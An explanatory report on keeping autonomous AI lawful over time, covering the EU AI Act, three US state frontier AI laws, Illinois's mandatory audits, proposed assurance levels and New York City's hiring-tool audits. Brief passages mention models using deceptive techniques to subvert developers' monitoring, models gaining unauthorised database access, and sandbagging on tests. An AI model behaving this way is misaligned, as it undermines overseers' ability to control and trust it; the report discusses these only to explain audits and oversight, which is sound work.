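# Keeping autonomous AI under law over time: audits, expiring certificates, human oversight, liability and review of the rules

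## Why one approval is not enough for an autonomous AI system

An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a task through many steps or decisions without a person approving each one. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and sort job applications. The familiar way to control a risky product is to approve it for sale once its maker has shown an authority or outside body that it is safe. But an AI system can behave quite differently six months later, because its makers have changed the software or its users have changed what they do with it. Legislatures and researchers have therefore proposed, and in some places enacted, rules that apply for as long as a system is in use, including independent audits, certificates that expire, incident reports, human oversight and powers to switch a system off. California also requires officials to re-examine the definitions in its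 AI law every year.

### What a law can ask of an autonomous system

Autonomy is a matter of degree. A spell-checker marks a word and waits for the writer, while an agent told to fill a vacancy may search for candidates, write to them, score their answers and book interviews before anyone looks at the result. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the state's statute on advanced AI, defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and New York's bill uses the same words (New York State Senate, 2026). The fewer steps people check, the more they have to rely on testing the system beforehand and on records that let them reconstruct what it did.

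People often ask for AI that is "aligned with human values", meaning roughly that it acts as people intend and respects what they care about. This is hard to write into a statute because people want different things from the same system. With a hiring tool, the employer wants a short list quickly, the applicant wants a fair reading, and the public has an interest in who gets work at all. No test measures human values as such, and a judge could not tell from the phrase alone whether a company had broken the law.

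Legislators can impose duties, limits and procedures on the people and companies responsible for an AI system. A duty might require a developer (whoever builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others) to publish its method of assessing risk. An example of a limit is the EU's ban on social scoring, the grading of people on their general conduct, which is one of nine practices the EU prohibits outright, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A yearly review is an example of a procedure. A company can meet every such requirement and still supply a system that many people would call badly aligned.

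US state law comes closest to the researchers' idea of misalignment in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the authorities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like its Californian and New York counterparts, includes cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The conduct counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An investigator could establish nearly all of this from logs. Whether the techniques were "deceptive" is harder to establish, because the word usually implies an intention and none of the three statutes defines it.

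### An example: the job-screening agent

Suppose a hospital group receives two thousand applications for nursing jobs and buys an agent from a small software firm to screen them. The agent reads each application, sends follow-up questions, scores the answers and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk AI, so the firm will have to go through a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. The firm pays a large AI company for access to the language model inside the agent, and the AI company replaces that model every few months.

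Say the firm completes its assessment in January 2028. In April the AI company replaces the model with a newer one, so the January tests were run on a model that is no longer in use. The newer model may be better on average and still rank particular people differently, perhaps because it gives more weight to fluent prose. In June the software firm fine-tunes the agent by training the model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case the hospital group's past hiring decisions and whatever bias they contain. In July it adds web search and a memory of earlier applicants. These additions don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the agent can now find a candidate's old social media posts or reuse a low score from an application two years ago.

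Other changes happen without new software. Applicants start to write their CVs with AI tools, so polished writing no longer indicates that a candidate is careful. The hospital group begins to use the agent for management jobs, although the firm tested it on nursing jobs. Both are examples of drift, a change over time in how a deployed system behaves or how well it suits its setting.

Then in November a researcher shows that the model can guess from gaps in employment which candidates have been ill, and ranks them lower as a result. The model could already do this when it went into service in April, but nobody had tested for it. People have also learned what frontier models can do only after the rules were written. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out California's law, describes risks that were hypothetical when the state passed the law and well documented a year later.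 Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

For a legislator, the main difference between these changes is whether someone decided to make them. A law can require whoever replaced the model, fine-tuned it or added the memory to report the change or test again. But no one decided that applicants should change their habits, and the AI company may not even know that those habits matter to a hospital.

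### Before release, after harm, and in between

Some rules apply before release, such as the EU's conformity assessment, and others apply after harm, such as those that let a court order compensation. Rules applied before release can prevent an injury altogether, but the people applying them have only test results and forecasts to go on. After harm, the facts are available, provided that someone notices them. A nurse rejected by an AI hiring system, for example, rarely sees how it ranked the applicants. The European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to judge whether a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage. If an AI system kills a great many people, compensation comes too late to be much of a remedy, though the prospect of paying it may still make a developer more careful.

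Most of the hospital group's year falls between these two moments. To cover that period, a law needs a trigger for reviewing the system again, which could be a date, an event, or continuous monitoring.

Dates are the simplest to enforce. All three state laws require a large developer to review, at least once a year, its safety framework, which is the published document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. But if the AI company replaces the job-screening agent's model every three months, the agent uses four models between annual reviews, and a reviewer who tests one of them learns only a little about the others.

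A requirement triggered by an event follows the technology more closely. Under the same state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The statutes leave each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company that would have to do the extra work also decides when that work is required.

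Continuous monitoring means measuring results all the time and investigating when they change. The hospital group could track, week by week, what share of applicants over fifty reach the short list. This would reveal drift that reviews tied to a calendar or a software release would miss. But it would catch only changes in what someone had thought to measure, and a fall in the share might come from the agent or from a change in who applies.

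Legislators can require renewal both on a fixed schedule and when circumstances change. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or earlier if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the reported information materially changes. This mechanism suits a fast-moving industry, but the statements currently cover only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the statutes don't require any finding about safety.

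### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in England described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital group could easily drop its agent in the first month, but it will hesitate once it has closed half its recruitment office. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible and proceeding in small steps that people could correct as they learned. The same reasoning supports approvals that expire. Ziosi describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves society exposed. California's law is meant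 to ease this choice by generating evidence for later policy.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), contrasted the exponential change of technology with the incremental change of social, economic and legal systems. The policy analyst Adam Thierer regards Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the same problem. The two differ in one respect, because legislating faster would ease the pacing problem but would not tell a parliament what to forbid. The EU's AI law shows how slow legislation can be. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Commission proposed the law in 2021, a chapter on general-purpose models was added during the negotiations, and the last rules will apply in August 2028. Over seven years, with a new model every four months, the job-screening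 agent would run on twenty-one different models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. That seems right, but a published document protects people only if someone reads it and has the power to act on it.

### The four laws that recur

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits the riskiest practices. Below these are high-risk systems. A system can fall into this class because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, or because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. A third class must meet transparency requirements, and the great majority of systems have no specific obligations under this scheme. General-purpose models have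 a separate chapter. The Act applies in stages, and an amending regulation, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the final two dates, which are for high-risk systems.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement of the rules then in force |
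| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The United States has no equivalent. Congress had yet to pass a comprehensive AI law in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but three states have passed statutes that share most of their wording. All three apply to frontier models, which they define as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). It is debatable whether computation is a good proxy for danger. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with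 more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The statutes focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

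California came first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The act takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Under the act, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian text, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it and have authority to write further rules.

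The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

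EU law will apply to the job-screening agent itself because of what it does, whereas the state laws apply only to the AI company behind it, and only if training its model took more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents whatever its revenue, but it needs a safety framework and takes on the other heavier duties only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. Unfairly rejecting nurses falls far short of what the state laws define as a catastrophe. The laws still help the software firm, because every new frontier model must come with a public report on its intended uses and restrictions, which the firm can check before it lets the replacement rank anyone.

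### Who does what

The software firm answers to the hospital group for the agent, but depends on a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect. The table shows how the work is usually divided, with the example alongside.

| Role | In the example | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company, for the model; the software firm, for the agent | Tests and documents the product, publishes what the law requires, reports serious incidents |
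| Deployer (whoever uses an AI system in its own work or services) | The hospital group | Uses the system for its intended purpose, watches the results, gives staff the time and authority to overrule it |
| Auditor | An outside firm with no financial stake in the developer | Examines the developer against a stated standard and writes a report, but cannot order changes |
| Regulator | An EU national authority for the agent; a state agency for the model | Receives reports, checks compliance and, under some laws, restricts or stops a system |
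| Court | A court hearing a claim by a rejected nurse under discrimination law, or by a state attorney general under a frontier AI law | Decides whether someone broke the law and orders penalties or compensation |
| Legislature | The European Parliament and Council; the state legislatures | Sets the duties and thresholds, and amends them when they no longer fit |

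## How a mandatory audit of an AI developer works

If the AI company behind the job-screening agent takes in more than $500 million a year and offers its model in Illinois, it will have to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to identify candidates before that date. California has passed two laws about auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one.

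### The Illinois audit, step by step

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, and a company that later grows into that class has 90 days to comply. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2029 would become a large developer on 1 January 2030 and would need an auditor from 1 April. As enacted, the Illinois act requires developers to publish a safety framework from the same day that they must have it audited, and it sets no deadline for the first report. An auditor who started work that day would have no Illinois framework to check, but most of these companies will already have a framework because California's law has required one since January 2026.

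The developer picks its own auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and whether and how much the developer pays may not depend on the findings. The act doesn't license auditors, limit how many years one firm may serve, or stop a developer from dropping an auditor whose report it disliked.

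The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of documents the company published in redacted form. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. The clause does not explicitly cover tests on the model or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a safety test would have to argue that the model itself is one of the necessary materials.

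The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviation and recommending improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. It names the people who did the work, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

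Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so the company initially decides what the state may read. The company must keep the full text while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

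A bad report carries no automatic penalty, and the company does not have to follow the recommendations. The attorney general may sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

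The audit tests compliance with one section of the act, which contains the rules on the safety framework, its yearly review, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are elsewhere, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported an incident on time. The act's wording is narrower than the description by Levi and colleagues, who say the audit covers the act's obligations in general. Oddly, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if the federal audits cover incident reporting, though its own audits need not.

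A bigger limit is that the developer writes the framework. The act lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities are considered dangerous, but the company sets those thresholds. Suppose two developers are worried about biological weapons. The first promises to have outside biologists run trials, and to hold back any model that helps novices plan a dangerous experiment. The second promises to give each model a multiple-choice exam in virology and have a committee discuss the score. If both keep their promises, both receive clean reports, although the second company's auditor has learned almost nothing about whether its model could help a novice. If the first company skips one of its trials, it receives a worse report than the second, even though it has tested its model more thoroughly.

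Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. Publication discourages this, since critics can compare a weak framework with a rival's, and a company that makes a material change must publish its justification within 30 days. The audit also checks whether the company did what it said, which outsiders can't check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely show the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, but an auditor with the unredacted files has a fair chance of finding out.

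But the auditor does not have to say whether the framework is good, whether the tests measure the right thing, or whether the model still behaves as it did when the company tested it. The auditor also will not look at harms short of a catastrophe, such as the unfair rejection of nurses.

Two proposals from June 2026 would have auditors judge adequacy as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, describes both. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill under which licensed private auditors would examine each large frontier developer twice a year. The auditors would check compliance with the law and assess whether the company's framework, governance and risk controls were adequate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that an independent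 evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk report. In it, the evaluator would assess whether the analysis was rigorous and the redactions fair, and would state any disagreement with the company about the level of risk.

Auditors have few legal standards for judging adequacy. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy without specifying what it must contain. They mention that governments could set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private organisations work out how to stay below it. Until that happens, a judgment of adequacy depends heavily on which auditor makes it.

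### California's two laws on auditors

California's legislators tried several times to make audits compulsory. One draft of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, and drafts of bills on health care and chatbots contained similar clauses. By July 2026 none of these requirements had become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that legislators were interested in auditing but had no agreed way to decide who may audit, by what standards, and who holds the auditor to account. The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 deal with the auditors first. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

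An independent verification organisation is an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of control by the companies they assess. Designated organisations may charge those companies market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. Before settling the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

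SB 813 states that no developer or deployer has to use one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A company might still want a designated auditor to reassure customers, or because the law treats an audit as relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm.

AB 1405 is stricter, because it applies to everyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct these audits without registering.

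To register, an auditor submits contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and an account of the standards it applies. The law relies on rules of conduct rather than an examination. Auditors may not assess their own work, and anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of a company must wait twelve months before auditing it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job at a company while they are auditing it, but they may join it afterwards. An earlier version of the law would have made them wait a year. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

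Licensed accountants can meet the law's standards of independence by following their profession's existing rules. If the agency finds a breach, the state accountancy board investigates. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. It also means some AI auditors will answer to a board whose experience is in financial accounts.

Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and a year before California's register must open. The first auditors of frontier developers will therefore start without the criteria or the register, and Illinois has no register of its own.

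### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both write "we found no evidence of danger" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues, a large group from universities, policy institutes and AI-testing organisations, propose that every audit report state how much confidence it supports, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

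| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model from the outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Carelessness; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
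| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; the right to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; material misstatements; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; sabotaged monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

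Suppose a company says its new model is poor at cyberattacks. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors give the model their own test problems for three weeks and find that it fails most of them. They accept the company's word on almost everything else, including how it trained the model. If the company has quietly built a more capable model for its own staff, the auditors will not find out.

At AAL-2 the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which gives them a good chance of noticing if the company ran five tests and published only the most favorable result. They also compare statistical signatures of the model they examined with those of the model on sale, to confirm that the two are the same, and check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The auditors still assume at this level that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone and that the parts they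 sampled resemble the rest.

An AAL-3 audit does without most of that trust. One of its main tools is compute accounting, which tracks how a company has used its chips. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, so a company that can't explain how it used a large share of its chips may have trained something in secret. But AAL-3 auditors still have to rely on the monitoring equipment. At AAL-4, they also dismantle samples of hardware to look for tampering, and they pay bounties to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

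They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they wrote that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with heavy investment.

An Illinois audit doesn't match any of these levels exactly. The right to unredacted documents and the detailed assessment of internal controls resemble AAL-2, but the act doesn't clearly entitle the auditor to test the model, which even an AAL-1 audit depends on. A cautious auditor and a cooperative company could agree on something close to AAL-2, but a less cooperative company could offer only documents to read on site. Cost may influence the choice, since $1 million is both the low estimate for an AAL-2 audit and the maximum fine for a first failure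 to have any audit, though skipping audits repeatedly would cost more and presumably attract attention.

### Private auditors, public auditors and a board to oversee them

Illinois and California both leave the auditing to private organisations. Brundage and colleagues also favour this, partly because they doubt governments alone could supply enough expertise or move fast enough. Private organisations can also pay more than a government department, which matters when AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

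The auditor has a conflict of interest because it works for the company it is judging. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to go easy. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues. A common safeguard elsewhere bars an audit firm from earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. If every client paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 per cent limit, or seven to meet the 15 per cent limit. That is hard when so few companies build frontier models, unless the firm also does plenty of other work.

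A public inspectorate would have no client to please and could have legal powers to demand documents. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably unavoidable at AAL-4, because the auditors would need access to national security information. But a government body would struggle to match private salaries, and a new administration could weaken it or turn it against companies the administration disliked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, though even he would have qualified third parties carry out the tests.

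A middle option is an audit standards board, which leaves the audits to private firms and supervises the firms. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit equivalent for AI. It would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation. The board could check an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether the findings agree. Many of its members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them. The federal discussion draft has a version of this arrangement, in which a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, receive their results and refer problems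 to the attorney general.

California's SB 813, as it stood in June 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and noted that established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts over many years. The legislature removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed the next day (BSA, 2026). The remaining agency can decide which auditors are credible, but the bill does not instruct it to define what makes a system safe.

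A standards board seems the most promising of these options, because it can improve the quality of audits without having to recruit enough inspectors to do them all. It would not by itself change who pays for audits. Anthropic has suggested government funding or a common pool to do that. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

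### Objections to compulsory audits

In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counters that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build up expertise. The Illinois act requires only large frontier developers to have an auditor, so demand in the first year will be small. Specialists are still scarce, and many own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, and letting people with recent industry ties do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also warn that auditors with modest fees may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit, and propose limited legal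 protection for those who follow good practice.

A related complaint is that there is no agreed way to audit an AI developer. BSA calls California's scheme premature because methods still vary with the type of system and risk, and official approval could favour one method too early. It also notes that SB 813 requires no minimum experience from applicants. The complaint about methods also applies to Illinois, whose act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", because Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. They do mention AEF-1, a first set of standards for people who test AI models, which covers matters such as access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

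BSA would rather require companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. Those are useful, but because the company does the work itself, outsiders can't tell from them whether it was done honestly. Anthropic made the better argument in 2024, that the way to learn what a good testing regime looks like is to build a prototype and collect evidence. An annual audit with published methods would produce some of that evidence. BSA's members also disagree about audits. One of them, OpenAI, publicly supported the Illinois bill.

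Giving auditors access to a developer's trade secrets carries risks. A frontier model's weights are worth a great deal to a thief, and an auditor who serves several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering a merger already handle similar risks by letting a small, separate team see the other company's confidential files. Software can help too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model while the evaluator and the developer keep their material hidden from each other, though only with small models not in commercial use.

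The Illinois approach of restricting notes and copies is cheaper, but it makes the audit harder to check. Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor with the same access to be able to repeat the key steps, which is difficult if the first auditor could not write them down. California will require registered auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. A firm that wanted to use the same audit work in both states could find that Illinois lets the developer stop it from keeping documents that California requires.

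That is a small example of fragmentation, the objection BSA presses hardest. AI products cross state borders, and BSA wants auditors to follow international standards, such as the more than twenty on AI published by a committee of the International Organization for Standardization. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable", which BSA considers too weak. TechNet, another trade association, points to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut. The three frontier AI laws share most of their wording, and their audit duties cannot yet conflict because only Illinois has one and SB 813 is voluntary. To avoid duplication, California can accept audits done for substantially similar requirements, and Illinois can accept an equivalent federal regime. But if five or six states adopt compulsory audits with different tests, the companies will have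 a reasonable complaint, and so will the public if scarce auditors spend their time reformatting the same findings.

The most worrying possibility is that an audit gives false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the company. The auditor may test the public model and never see a riskier one that staff use internally. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still do damage as part of an agent that can search the web and run programs. The company may relax a safety filter soon after the auditor leaves. Companies that know what auditors measure may improve those things and neglect the rest.

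An audit with these limits is still no worse than no audit, provided readers know how thorough it was. It would help if the report stated an assurance level and listed what the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 requires such a list, including any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. An Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, but it need not list what was missing.

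## What earlier audit laws have produced

The first compulsory audits of AI developers in Illinois are more than a year away, but other audit laws have been in force long enough to have a record. New York City began enforcing a requirement for yearly audits of hiring software in 2023. The largest online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when a factory no longer picks and pays its own environmental auditor.

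### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that there is no list of approved auditors. Anyone impartial may do the audit if they did not help build or use the tool and have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

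The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. The city's rules, in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, call the result the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens applicants and passes 320 of 800 men and 300 of 1,000 women to a recruiter. It has selected 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

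Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 usually leads to closer scrutiny for discrimination. This is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in the example means fewer than 36 people. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, so an audit that did only what the law requires would not catch a job-screening agent that marks people down for employment gaps caused by illness. The law also sets no limit on how old the data may be, provided the summary explains where they came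 from, so this year's ratios could describe a model that the vendor replaced months ago.

### The null compliance study

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job applicant would, for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They checked 391 employers, most of them firms that recruit Cornell graduates, and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) still counted only about 25 companies with posted audits.

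The students found no report for 95 per cent of employers, but the study cannot show how many of these were breaking the law. Some may not use these tools, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have posted the report somewhere the students did not find.

An employer may also have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations because of how each describes its hiring process, and outsiders cannot check those descriptions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never subject to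 it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits are below 0.8, but employers with bad results had good reason not to publish. A lawyer for a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, while the fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

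Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditing experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and also concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the industry told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

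The law changed some behaviour. One employer told the Cornell team that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It is hard to say whether its applicants are better off, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department in charge had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's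 staff also rang the city's hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator advised one caller to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review left out the much larger group that had not, where the most serious breaches would be. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power but rarely used it.

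The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department relies on complaints and its hotline loses most of them.

### Audits of the largest online platforms in the EU

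The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these services must commission an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each obligation, and recommends a remedy with either of the last two. The service then publishes the report. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Platforms added to the list in 2024 had their first reports due in 2025, so ChatGPT's will probably come in 2027.

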